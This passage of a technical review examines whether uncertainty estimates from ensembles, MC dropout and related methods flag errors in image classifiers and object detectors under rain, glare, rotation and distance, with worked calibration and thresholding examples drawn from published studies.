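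Ensemble members usually share an architecture and all their training images, which makes their errors overlap. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) measured this effect on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Networks trained on different sets of 10,000 photographs disagreed on about 70% of the test photographs. Networks trained on the same photographs, differing only in their starting weights, disagreed on about 59%. Both groups misclassified about 68% of the test photographs. The test photographs were similar in kind to the training photographs, so the members' errors overlap even before the data shifts.

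The overlap may grow further from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often drift towards a single constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best guess a network could make without any input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training labels. The drift appeared on eight datasets, including photographs with artificial noise and blur, but not on images deliberately altered to fool the network. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker features in the later layers, so the network's bias terms, which are the same for every input, dominated the output.

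All members of an ensemble train on the same labels, so they share this constant. If their predictions all move towards it as inputs get further from the training data, the members disagree less while the entropy of each prediction rises. Kang and colleagues did not test ensembles, so this is only an inference from their result.

The same drift would be worse for a detector, because nearly all its candidate boxes contain background. If one candidate box in 1,000 contains a car and the network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, the best constant score for "car" is 0.001, which has an entropy of 0.008 nats. A detector whose scores drifted to this value in heavy rain would output no detections, and both kinds of uncertainty would be low.

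Xia and Bouganis tested the argument for rising disagreement by training an ensemble of five classifiers on 200 ImageNet classes and showing it photographs of other classes. On photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, mutual information separated unfamiliar from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.820. The entropy of a single network did better, at 0.896. They argue that members have to be confident to disagree much. Two members that give a class 0.05 and 0.95 have a mutual information of 0.49 nats, but two that give it 0.4 and 0.6 have only 0.02. The unfamiliar photographs mostly made each member unsure, which left little room for disagreement. Mutual information did best on a set of images chosen because they had made a network confidently wrong.

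These were new classes rather than new conditions, and the ensemble members did not behave identically. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that independently trained networks vary widely in how well they detect unfamiliar images. This variation makes ensembles useful even where disagreement between members is a poor signal. In the test by Xia and Bouganis, the average entropy of the five members scored 0.917 on the iNaturalist photographs, better than the single network.

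### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

A classifier only has to keep the information that separates its training classes and can discard the rest. An unfamiliar image may then produce nearly the same features as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse. If a network's features for "car" consist of wheels, a windscreen and a number plate, a motorised tricycle with all three can produce nearly the same features as a car. Dropout in later layers can't restore the difference, and neither can an ensemble that shares the encoder or a density model fitted to the features.

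Kendall and Gal mention a fatal crash in May 2016 in which an assisted-driving car's perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Feature collapse would explain such an error, though the crash alone can't establish that this was the cause.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe two remedies. Training can force the network to preserve extra information, for example by making it reconstruct the image from its features. Alternatively, it can tie distances between features h to distances between images x:

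L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The lower bound stops different images from sharing the same features. But raw pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images are, because moving a camera slightly changes almost every pixel, while a pedestrian far down the street covers only a few.

These remedies did not guarantee useful estimates. Postels and colleagues tested DDU, which uses the distance constraint and fits a Gaussian mixture to the features, on networks that classify pixels rather than detect objects. The test used simulated street scenes with increasing rain and a progressively lower sun. DDU's uncertainty separated wrong from correct pixels with an AUROC of 0.467, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.854 for ordinary entropy and 0.863 for an ensemble. Postels and colleagues suggest that much of the information in the features is unrelated to whether a prediction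 is right. For instance, a wet car may have unusual features and still be easy to recognise.

### Saturated probabilities

Disagreement can also disappear in the last step, when the network converts logits into probabilities. Suppose five ensemble members each give "car" a higher logit than the only alternative, by 8, 12, 15, 20 and 30. These differences have a variance of 58, but every probability for "car" is above 0.999 and the mutual information is only about 0.0001 nats. Differences of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of only 2, but their mutual information is 0.18 nats. Detectors that score each class separately use a logistic function, which saturates in the same way.

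Kendall and Gal avoided this problem in their pixel-class test by measuring the variance of the logits. That variance rose by a large amount, but mutual information, which is calculated from probabilities, might not have risen as much.

Networks are sometimes highly confident on unfamiliar inputs. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on handwritten digits and gave them letters, and most methods produced confident predictions. This is the opposite of the drift found by Kang and colleagues, who acknowledge that they can't yet say exactly when or how far networks drift.

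### Dropout around a single solution

In the approximation behind MC dropout, each weight follows a mixture of two narrow distributions, one centred on its learned value and the other on zero. All passes therefore stay near one solution, whereas ensemble members can reach different ones. If the trained network has no feature that distinguishes a wet road from a reflection of the sky, no dropout pass has one either.

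Which layers have dropout also matters. Ovadia and colleagues found that, on corrupted photographs, a network with dropout only before its last layer did worse than an ordinary network, while one with dropout throughout did better than an ordinary network with recalibrated scores. Detectors often have dropout only in their later layers, though usually in several of them.

### Uncertainty that collapses or levels off

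Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows and rise with the number of weights, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested both expectations in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, using ensembles of ten networks and MC dropout. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, was low for large networks trained on few images. It should have been highest in this region, which they call the hole.

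They then used the mutual information to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. The AUROC fell below 0.5 both for large networks with little training data and for small networks with a lot of it, so these networks tended to give the unfamiliar pictures lower uncertainty. Large networks with plenty of data separated the two sets well. Fellaji and Pennerath do not know the cause, and most of their networks were simple, without convolutions. Their result is still a reason to be careful with a large detector trained on a few hundred drone images, although pretraining on other images might change the outcome.

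In other cases the uncertainty rises only up to a point. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression*, Zangeneh, Dekel and colleagues (2025) studied networks that estimate a camera's position and direction from one image. They trained the networks on one route through a university campus and tested them on another that overlapped it only partly and had different lighting. The median position error exceeded 20 metres. Their uncertainty measure, based on how probable a prediction is under a model of the training data, rose with the error at first but became insensitive to larger errors. Its rank correlation with position error was 0.62, or 0.75 without the errors above 50 metres. The dropout baseline reached only 0.10.

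Uncertainty that levels off is less harmful than uncertainty that collapses. If the uncertainty stays high, a robot can still reject the prediction, even though the estimate no longer shows how bad the prediction is. Zangeneh and colleagues make this point about a competing method whose uncertainty reaches a fixed maximum.

### Image classifiers under increasing corruption

Testing at several levels of corruption reveals more than testing a single shift from one dataset to another. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of distortion at five intensities to photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell as the intensity increased, and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, rose for every method. Ensembles did best at high intensities, and five members gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Temperature scaling,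 which rescales the logits using images like the training data, worked well on clean photographs but much less well on heavily distorted ones.

Calibration error can grow even as a network becomes less confident. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% while average confidence falls from 92% to 70%, the gap between them widens from 2 to 20 percentage points because the network's uncertainty has risen too little to match the drop in accuracy.

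*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that an ensemble's calibration worsens as its members disagree more, on CIFAR-10 and on a shifted dataset with the same classes. High disagreement can therefore flag a suspicious image, but the members' averaged probability may still be unreliable.

Postels and colleagues measured how well uncertainty separates wrong from correct predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, rather than calibration. The AUROC was 0.866 with MC dropout, 0.850 with an ensemble and 0.782 with an ordinary network's entropy. But they pooled clean and corrupted photographs, which can inflate the AUROC, as it did for the invented detector A.

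None of these results come from detectors. A detector can drop boxes when an image is distorted, which can hide a rise in its average uncertainty. This can't happen with a classifier because it gives an answer for every image, however distorted.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty in practice

Aleatoric uncertainty is usually estimated as the average entropy of a few predictions, and epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information calculated from the same predictions. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports an ImageNet ensemble in which the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. It also describes tests in which they did about equally well at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting disagreement between human annotators. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between the two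 reached 0.91 for one Bayesian method.

*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why it is difficult to separate uncertainty due to ambiguity from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Suppose a model gives a vehicle a 50% chance of being labelled "car" and 50% "van". The model then receives one annotator's answer, "van", as an input and predicts a second annotator's answer. If the vehicle is truly ambiguous and annotators choose at random, the prediction should stay at 50%. If the model merely hasn't learned about this vehicle, the first answer is informative and the prediction should move towards "van". Learning to make this second prediction requires two independent labels per input. With only one label per object, as is usual in detection datasets, a model can learn its total uncertainty but cannot split it into these two kinds without further assumptions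 about the data.

Some newer methods reportedly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty better. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), epistemic uncertainty was related to errors, while aleatoric uncertainty was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. The aleatoric estimate followed human disagreement only where the training data recorded it, consistent with the theory. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports a weaker correlation between the two estimates than older methods produced on regression problems.

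The evidence closest to object detection comes from *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, which used features from YOLOv8 detectors to track people. The correlation between its aleatoric and epistemic estimates was 0.048, and aleatoric uncertainty was higher for boxes with a lower IoU. The low correlation is weak evidence on its own, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.57 to 0.24 between the smallest and the largest YOLOv8 model. The paper presents this as a success, but Fellaji and Pennerath treat a fall with model size as a sign that the estimate is wrong.

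A proper test needs data whose true uncertainty is known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026) built 13 partly synthetic datasets of this kind in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They note that researchers still have no universally accepted definition of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty. Until a similar test exists for detection, it is safer to read a detector's "epistemic" output as disagreement between predictions, whatever its source.

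### What the mechanisms predict for the four conditions

Rain can raise both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so total entropy should rise as the rain gets heavier. Disagreement should rise in light rain, then level off or fall if the scores approach those of background. The average uncertainty over the remaining boxes could then seem acceptable even as the detector misses more objects. Training on rainy images should remove much of the epistemic uncertainty, but not the aleatoric uncertainty from hidden edges.

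Glare is more likely to make detectors miss objects with low uncertainty. An overexposed patch is smooth and white, like sky or a pale wall, which detectors learn to treat as background. If feature collapse occurs, uncertainty should be low inside the patch and higher around its edge, where objects remain partly visible.

Rotation preserves nearly all the information in an image, so the rise in uncertainty should be mainly epistemic, with mutual information growing faster than the average entropy of single passes. If both grow at the same rate, the detector probably isn't separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty should rise little for objects that look similar at every angle or for detectors trained on rotated images. The detector could also give a rotated object the wrong label with low uncertainty if the object's features match another class.

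For distant objects, the expected change in uncertainty depends on how many small objects the training images contain. Street datasets contain many, so aleatoric uncertainty should rise more than epistemic uncertainty. If a detector was trained on close-ups, both should rise. At very small sizes, weak features should push the scores towards background, and the object disappears from the output. Box variance shrinks with the box, so a test has to divide the variance by the square of the box's size.

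## Whether wrong detections carry higher uncertainty

Studies that compare false and correct detections consistently find higher average uncertainty on the false ones. But the two groups overlap so much that rejecting uncertain detections also discards many correct ones, and the detector's ordinary confidence score often separates the groups almost as well as uncertainty does. The apparent size of the difference depends a great deal on how researchers measure it.

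### Measuring how well uncertainty ranks errors

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. It needs no threshold and doesn't depend on how many detections are false. A detector with 1 false detection in 1,000 can therefore have the same AUROC as one with 500 in 1,000, although rejecting uncertain detections is far more useful when 500 are false.

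AUROC depends on which boxes the detector outputs. Suppose a detector makes 100 false detections, and its uncertainty separates them from the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.70. An engineer lowers the confidence threshold, which adds 900 false detections on empty road. If all 900 have higher uncertainty than every correct detection, the AUROC rises to 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.97, but the original 100 errors are as hard to spot as before.

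Minimum uncertainty error, which Miller and colleagues used to compare grouping algorithms, averages the rates at which the best threshold rejects correct detections and accepts false ones. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* that this equals one minus the balanced accuracy. The group of correct detections and the group of false ones have equal weight, whatever their sizes. An error of 30% could mean that the best threshold rejects 30% of the correct detections and accepts 30% of the false ones. With 900 correct and 100 false detections, that threshold would remove 270 correct detections and 70 false ones. Finding the best threshold also requires knowing which detections are false, so an error calculated with a threshold chosen on the test images is slightly optimistic.

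Both measures depend only on the order of the uncertainties. Halving every value changes neither, so they can't show whether a detector is calibrated.

### Measuring calibration and overall quality

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts detections into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of detections that are correct:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |p_b − c_b|

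Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, n the total number, p_b the share that is correct and c_b the average confidence. The ECE can be low even when confidence doesn't separate correct detections from wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 detections are correct and all 1,000 have a confidence of 0.9, the ECE is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5.

The detection version, D-ECE, can also sort the boxes by position and size. Suppose half of a detector's boxes are small and half are large, and all have a confidence of 0.8. If 60% of the small boxes and 100% of the large ones are correct, 80% are correct overall and the ECE is 0. With separate bins for the two sizes, each bin is off by 0.2, so the D-ECE is 0.2. Finer bins reveal more of these cancelling errors, but each bin holds fewer detections, so chance inflates the D-ECE.

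AUROC, uncertainty error, ECE and D-ECE all leave out missed objects. Probability-based detection quality (PDQ), the measure on which Yang and colleagues compared GroupEnsemble with its rivals, includes them. It pairs detections with labelled objects and gives each pair a quality

q = √(label quality × spatial quality)

Label quality is the probability that the detector gives to the correct class. Spatial quality is high if the detector's uncertain box gives a high probability to the pixels of the object and a low one to pixels outside the labelled box. The overall score is then

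PDQ = Σ q / (matched pairs + false detections + missed objects)

If a detector gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the spatial quality is 0.4, q is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If a second pair has a q of 0.7, and there is also one false detection and one missed object, PDQ is (0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.325, or 32.5 on the scale from 0 to 100.

Each false detection adds 1 to the denominator of PDQ, whether the detector was 51% or 99% confident. PDQ can therefore improve because the box variances fit better, even if false detections are no easier to reject. The high PDQ of GroupEnsemble combined with MC dropout therefore doesn't show whether wrong detections have higher uncertainty than correct ones.

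### Average uncertainty on good and bad boxes

Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, made one of the first detailed comparisons of uncertainty and detection accuracy. Their detector found vehicles with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, instead of a camera. They trained it on 29 drives from KITTI and tested it on 2,010 frames from six others. For each candidate detection, they ran the last layers 40 times with half of the units switched off, and kept candidates whose average vehicle probability exceeded 0.5. Predictive entropy, mutual information and the variance of the predicted box all fell as the box's overlap with the labelled vehicle (IoU) rose.

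They then plotted the most accurate detections (IoU above 0.8) and the worst (IoU below 0.1). The most accurate mostly had low entropy and low mutual information. The worst varied widely on both measures, so high uncertainty was common among them but far from universal.

Comparing only the two extremes makes wrong detections look easier to separate from correct ones than they are in practice. The network's F1 score was 0.732 when a correct detection required an IoU of at least 0.1 and 0.042 when it required at least 0.8. From these figures, only a few percent of the detections can have been in the accurate group, and more than half must have been between the two groups. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a box with an IoU of 0.45 counts as false and one with 0.55 as correct, but there is little reason for their uncertainties to differ. The plots show a trend, but Feng and colleagues report neither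 an AUROC nor the effect of a rejection threshold, which would show how useful that trend is.

Average uncertainty over a whole set of images is even less informative about errors. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Single Stage Object Detection*, Mielke (2025) artificially corrupted COCO images at five levels of severity and measured the uncertainty of YOLOv8 detectors, using ensembles of 20 networks and MC dropout with 20 passes. With Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty about the class rose by about 45%, while its epistemic uncertainty about the box peaked at the third level and then fell.

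Mielke attributes the fall in box uncertainty to survivorship bias, so the fall isn't reassuring. A single benchmark detector output 4.88 detections per image without noise and only 0.08 at the highest severity. The average diameter of its boxes grew from 214 to 406 pixels because mostly large objects were still detected. The analysis also drops any object that fewer than half of the networks or passes found, and these are the objects on which they disagree most. Since the averages combine correct and false detections, they can't show which of the two became more uncertain.

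### A large gap between averages, but a weak threshold

*ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sahu, Sural and colleagues, October 2025) finds higher uncertainty for wrong detections than for correct ones. The method changes the colour and brightness of each detected object, runs the detector again and measures how much the object's score and box vary. Unlike MC dropout, it keeps the network fixed and varies the input. A detection that depends on an object's exact colour gets a high uncertainty, which may or may not reflect a lack of training data.

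In a test of YOLOv8 on 1,484 street images from the nuImages dataset, false detections had higher average variance than correct ones. The variance was 5.8 times as high for the box's horizontal position, 9.2 times for its vertical position, 9.3 times for its width, 11.4 times for its height and 4.2 times for the confidence score.

These ratios suggest that false detections should be easy to remove. Sahu and colleagues combined the box and score variances into one number and tried several limits on it, with these results (the precision figures follow from the counts):

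| Minimum confidence score | Uncertainty limit | Correct detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | 3,349 | 938 | 78.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.146 | 3,186 | 640 | 83.3% |
| 0.01 | none | 4,818 | 1,864 | 72.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.146 | 3,719 | 685 | 84.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 4,156 | 908 | 82.1% |

At a minimum score of 0.25, the uncertainty limit keeps 95% of correct detections but removes only 32% of false ones. Its uncertainty error is about 36%, not far from the 50% that a useless measure would get.

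A minority of extreme values can produce a large gap between averages. Suppose every correct detection has an uncertainty of 1. Of 100 false detections, 68 also have an uncertainty of 1, and the other 32 have an uncertainty of 24. The average for false detections is 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 24 ≈ 8.4, more than eight times the average for correct ones, yet about two thirds of the false detections can't be distinguished from correct ones by their uncertainty.

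The larger box ratios may also have had little effect on the limit. The combined number gives the box variance a weight of 0.25 and the score variance 0.75. On the reported scales, the score variance is hundreds of times as large as the box variance. Unless Sahu and colleagues rescaled the values first, the combined number is almost entirely score variance, which had the smallest ratio of the five.

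How much a limit of this quality helps depends on how many detections are false to begin with. Take a detector with 1,000 detections, of which 100 are false:

| | Before | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| False | 100 | 68 | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 923 | 77 |

Filtering raises precision from 90.0% to 855 / 923 = 92.6%. Of the 77 rejected detections, 32 were false and 45 were correct, so more than half of the rejections were mistakes. This share is larger for better detectors. In the nuImages test, where 22% of the detections were false before filtering, 298 of the 461 rejected detections (65%) were false and 35% were correct.

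### Thresholds for mistakes of unequal cost

Whether it is worth losing 45 correct detections to remove 32 false ones depends on the cost of each mistake. A correct detection that the threshold rejects becomes a missed object. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues write the total cost as

cost = C_missed × (missed objects) + C_false × (false detections)

In the example, the threshold adds 45 × C_missed and saves 32 × C_false, so it helps only if a false detection is more than 45 / 32 = 1.4 times as harmful as a missed object. That may be true of an app that identifies edible mushrooms, one of the paper's cases, because labelling a poisonous mushroom as edible is worse than overlooking an edible one. It is less likely to be true of a car that has to detect pedestrians, although a false detection can also make the car brake dangerously.

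If nobody can put a price on the mistakes, the F1 score offers a rough test. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues derive when a threshold improves it. Let C, F and M be the numbers of correct detections, false detections and missed objects before thresholding. Let a be the share of correct detections that the threshold rejects and m the share of false detections that it removes. Precision rises if m is greater than a. Recall, the share of objects found, can only fall. F1 rises if

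a (C + F + M) < m F

For the 1,000 detections, the left side is at least 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 and the right side is 0.32 × 100 = 32, so F1 falls even though precision rises. If the detector had missed no objects before thresholding, F1 would drop from 0.947 to 0.938. Raising F1 would require removing more than half of the false detections. For the actual nuImages counts, thresholding improves F1 only if the detector had already missed fewer than about 1,836 objects. It had missed at least 1,469, because it found that many more objects when the minimum score was 0.01.

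A threshold that loses 5% of the correct detections cannot pass this test if the detector is very accurate. The EfficientDet detector that Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues trained on KITTI made about 2 false detections for every 100 correct ones. Such a threshold would remove at most 2 false detections for every 5 correct ones it loses, which lowers F1 even if every false detection is uncertain enough to be removed.

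Since real costs are hard to specify, the method asks for a budget for one of the two mistakes. A user can require the threshold to keep at least 95% of the correct detections, and the method then removes as many false ones as it can. Alternatively, the user can require it to remove at least 95% of the false detections, and it then keeps as many correct ones as it can. The procedure has four steps:

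1. Run the detector on labelled validation images and mark each detection as correct or false at a chosen IoU threshold.
2. Try every possible uncertainty threshold and record the shares of correct and false detections that it rejects.
3. Discard the thresholds that break the budget, and choose the one with the fewest mistakes of the other kind.
4. Repeat this for weighted sums of several uncertainties, and search for the weights that give the best result on average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.75.

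Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues tested it on KITTI, on the more varied driving images of BDD100K, and on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes on which they ran the detector trained on BDD100K. The sum included the entropy of the class prediction, the aleatoric uncertainty that the network learned to output for the box, and the epistemic uncertainty about the box from ten passes of MC dropout. For a budget that kept 95% of the correct detections, the results were:

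| Test images | False detections removed | Removed without MC dropout | Uncertainty error | Weight of epistemic box uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 72% | 71% | 17% | 0.03 |
| BDD100K | 38% | 38% | 33% | 0.00 |
| CODA | 46% | 44% | 30% | 0.00 |

The uncertainty errors on BDD100K and CODA are only 3 points apart, but the share of false detections removed differs by 8 points. This is why Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues prefer to report what a threshold achieves when a set share of correct detections must be kept. Raising that share from 95% to 98% roughly halved the number of false detections that the threshold caught.

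Calibrating or scaling the uncertainties mattered more than choosing the weights. Without either, the uncertainties identified at most 15% of the false detections on KITTI and 2% on BDD100K. Dividing each box uncertainty by the box's width or height helped most, because a single limit in pixels mostly rejects large boxes. Feng and colleagues found almost no relation between aleatoric box uncertainty and IoU in their lidar detector, while in these camera detectors, aleatoric uncertainty relative to box size was among the best indicators of a false detection. The two results don't contradict each other, because the sensor and the scaling both differ.

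### Whether epistemic uncertainty adds to the plain score

Every detector already outputs a confidence score, and false detections tend to have low scores. An uncertainty estimate is worth computing only if it distinguishes false detections from correct ones with similar scores.

An uncertainty measure can have a high AUROC without adding information beyond the detection score. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction. If the only options are "car" and "not a car", that entropy is 0.69 nats at an average score of 0.5, 0.20 at 0.95 and 0.06 at 0.99. High-scoring detections therefore must have low mutual information. If most of them are correct, mutual information separates correct from false detections partly because it tracks the score.

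Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, compared the plain score with MC dropout, with the gradients described earlier, and with MetaDetect, which uses the overlapping boxes that non-maximum suppression discards. All three use a small additional model to turn their numbers into a probability of being correct. The AUROC for YOLOv3 was:

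| Method | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence score | 0.898 | 0.838 | 0.965 |
| MC dropout, 30 passes | 0.953 | 0.896 | 0.976 |
| Gradients | 0.946 | 0.881 | 0.980 |
| MetaDetect | 0.944 | 0.872 | 0.982 |
| All three combined | 0.965 | 0.916 | 0.986 |

MC dropout outperforms the score by 0.06 on the everyday photographs in Pascal VOC and COCO, and by 0.01 on KITTI. Combining the methods improves the results slightly more, so they provide partly different information.

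However, the comparison favours the uncertainty methods. The additional model was trained on labelled detections, while the score was not adjusted using them, so part of the gain may come from this training. The AUROC also includes boxes with scores as low as 0.0001 on Pascal VOC and KITTI and 0.01 on COCO, which left about 100 boxes per image. Nearly all of these are false, and many are easy to reject, like the 900 boxes on empty road. The training and test images came from the same datasets (different years for Pascal VOC), so the results don't show how the methods perform under a distribution shift.

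The additional model also improved calibration. On KITTI, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct detections was 0.227 for the score and 0.014 with MC dropout. Since the model is trained to output the probability that a detection is correct, a simple recalibration of the score might also have closed much of the gap.

Riedlinger and colleagues also examined the 1,152 pedestrians in their KITTI test images, where the best method depended on how false detections and missed pedestrians were weighted. When both counted equally, the plain score did best, with about 350 errors in total. When the detector could miss at most 50 pedestrians, the score produced about 1,200 false detections, MC dropout or gradients 600 to 700, and the combination about 450. The uncertainty methods are therefore most useful when a detector has to keep many low-scoring boxes to miss very few pedestrians.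 On the same test set, gradients also raised mean average precision by one to two percentage points at low thresholds, but MC dropout did about as well as the score.

The nuImages counts show a similar advantage for the colour changes of Sahu and colleagues. With a minimum score of 0.01 and an uncertainty limit of 0.19, the detector keeps 4,156 correct and 908 false detections. No threshold on the score alone matches this, because thresholds of 0.25 or higher keep at most 3,349 correct detections and lower thresholds keep at least 938 false ones.

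This is good evidence that the variance contains information the score lacks, with two reservations. Sahu and colleagues appear to have chosen the weights on the test images, which favours their method. Their detector's low scores were also unusually poorly calibrated, since 61% of the 2,395 detections that scored between 0.01 and 0.25 were correct. The variance would add less information if the detector were better calibrated.

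In contrast, netidee's *Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches* (2025) found that an ensemble, MC dropout and evidential learning all failed to beat one minus the plain confidence score on minimum uncertainty error. The comparison used detectors based on YOLO11n, a small model, trained on Cityscapes and tested on Cityscapes, on Cityscapes with artificial fog and rain, and on KITTI. The post plots the results without giving the values, so the size of the differences is unclear. The thesis behind it, Hofstätter's *Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection* (2025), extends the comparison to six driving datasets and also concludes that complex methods often do no better than the simple baseline.

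The design of the methods may explain some of this. To save computation, Hofstätter changed only the part of the network that predicts the class. The ensemble members share everything else, and no method measures uncertainty about the box. But the uncertainty error in the netidee comparison is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and at the higher thresholds many false detections have the right class and a slightly misplaced box. Class uncertainty is unlikely to identify these. The plain score may do better, because YOLO detectors learn scores that partly reflect how well the box fits.

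The entropy of the class scores did clearly worse than the plain score in the same comparison, possibly because entropy is low for both very low and very high scores. Scores of 0.05 and 0.95 both have an entropy of 0.20 nats, so a box the detector nearly rejected gets the same uncertainty as one it scored highly. The post suggests that pretrained detectors are already well calibrated, but uncertainty error doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the detections are ranked.

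The weights that Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found also suggest that epistemic uncertainty does little to identify wrong detections. Their search could give the epistemic uncertainty about the box any weight from 0 to 1, and the resulting weight was 0.03 on KITTI and 0.00 on the other two datasets. Even on CODA, where unusual scenes should make epistemic uncertainty more useful, it added nothing to entropy and aleatoric uncertainty. They attribute most false detections to noisy images rather than a lack of training images. Leaving out MC dropout also cut the time per image from 190 to 32 milliseconds.

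Another possible explanation for the zero weights is that Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues' MC dropout produced too little disagreement between passes. They switched off only 5% of the units, because the detector became much less accurate at 10%. In Mielke's tests on YOLOv8, MC dropout approached the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble only with dropout in the final part of the network and a rate of at least 30%. With dropout just before that part, epistemic uncertainty barely changed as the images got worse. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues also left epistemic uncertainty about the class out of the weighted sum, so it might still be useful even though epistemic uncertainty about the box got zero weight. The zero weights are a good reason not to run ten passes of weak dropout, but they don't show whether a full ensemble of detectors would do better.

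## What tests on example images can show

Calculating an AUROC or counting the false detections that a threshold removes requires labelled images, and labels for unusual conditions are expensive. Papers on detector uncertainty therefore often use a few example images to show what happens far from the training data.

The researchers choose a few images that look unlike the training set and run the detector on them. They draw every box that scores above a threshold and print its uncertainty beside it. Then they look for visible errors, such as a box on an empty patch of road, and check whether the uncertainty is higher there than elsewhere.

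No published study seems to have tested one detector under rain, glare, rotation and distance together. The closest is probably netidee's comparison of methods on one small detector, which includes artificial rain and fog but not glare or rotation. The published example images come from different networks with different sensors and measures of uncertainty, so they can't be treated as a single test.

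### Ghosts, trucks and a missed pedestrian

The lidar study by Feng and colleagues includes pictures of trucks and of false detections, which they call "ghost" objects. They observed that both often had high epistemic uncertainty about their class. Boxes with odd shapes, such as very short and tall ones, often had high epistemic uncertainty about their location. They attribute these results to training data with few big vehicles, no abnormally shaped objects and no ghosts.

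This explanation makes sense for trucks but less so for ghosts. A ghost is a bit of roadside that the network mistakes for a vehicle, and the training drives contained plenty of roadside. Trucks also complicate the case for rejecting uncertain detections, because a threshold that removes ghosts may also remove correct detections of trucks.

Feng and colleagues use these pictures to illustrate detections with high epistemic uncertainty. The pictures show that some uncertain detections are ghosts, but they don't show how many ghosts are uncertain. Testing that requires starting from the false detections and looking up their uncertainty. The study's plot of its worst boxes does this, and their uncertainties varied widely. A later review, also by Feng and colleagues, credits several studies with verifying that epistemic uncertainty is related to detections unlike the training samples. The evidence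 from these pictures is too weak to verify that relationship.

In *EvCenterNet*, Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues (2023) trained their evidential detector on 3,712 KITTI images and showed its output on BDD100K and nuImages. They drew a smaller and a larger box around each predicted box to show the uncertainty in its width and height. In one BDD100K image, some boxes are wrong and have a high variance, while in another the boxes fit well and the variance is low. In a nuImages image, the detector misses a pedestrian far from the camera, so it gives no box or variance for that pedestrian. They conclude that the uncertainty follows the quality of the box in almost all cases.

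The two BDD100K images come from a validation set of 10,000. Nallapareddy and colleagues measured the quality of their box uncertainty only on KITTI. For BDD100K and nuImages they report only mean average precision, so their conclusion about uncertainty on unfamiliar images is based on the example images. For pedestrians, mean average precision was 23.3% on BDD100K and 26.3% on nuImages. With accuracy this low, there must be many detection errors on both sets, and the missed pedestrian is unlikely to be an exception.

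The drawn boxes can also make the uncertainty estimates look better than they are. In a KITTI image, the predicted box on a black car is too large, and the inner box fits the car perfectly. If the predicted box had been too small, the outer box might have fitted instead. The variance also covers only width and height, so a box of the right size in the wrong place could have a very low variance.

Neither of two example images from Valdenegro-Toro shows an object detector's epistemic uncertainty failing to rise. In the first, a greyscale photograph, plates are confidently labelled "person", but the numbers beside the boxes are plain confidence scores. An ensemble might have disagreed about the plates, so the image doesn't show whether epistemic uncertainty would have revealed the mistake. The second, a railway scene, does include an uncertainty measure, entropy, which looks unremarkable, but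 the network is a U-Net, which assigns a class to every pixel and outputs no boxes.

### What a few images establish

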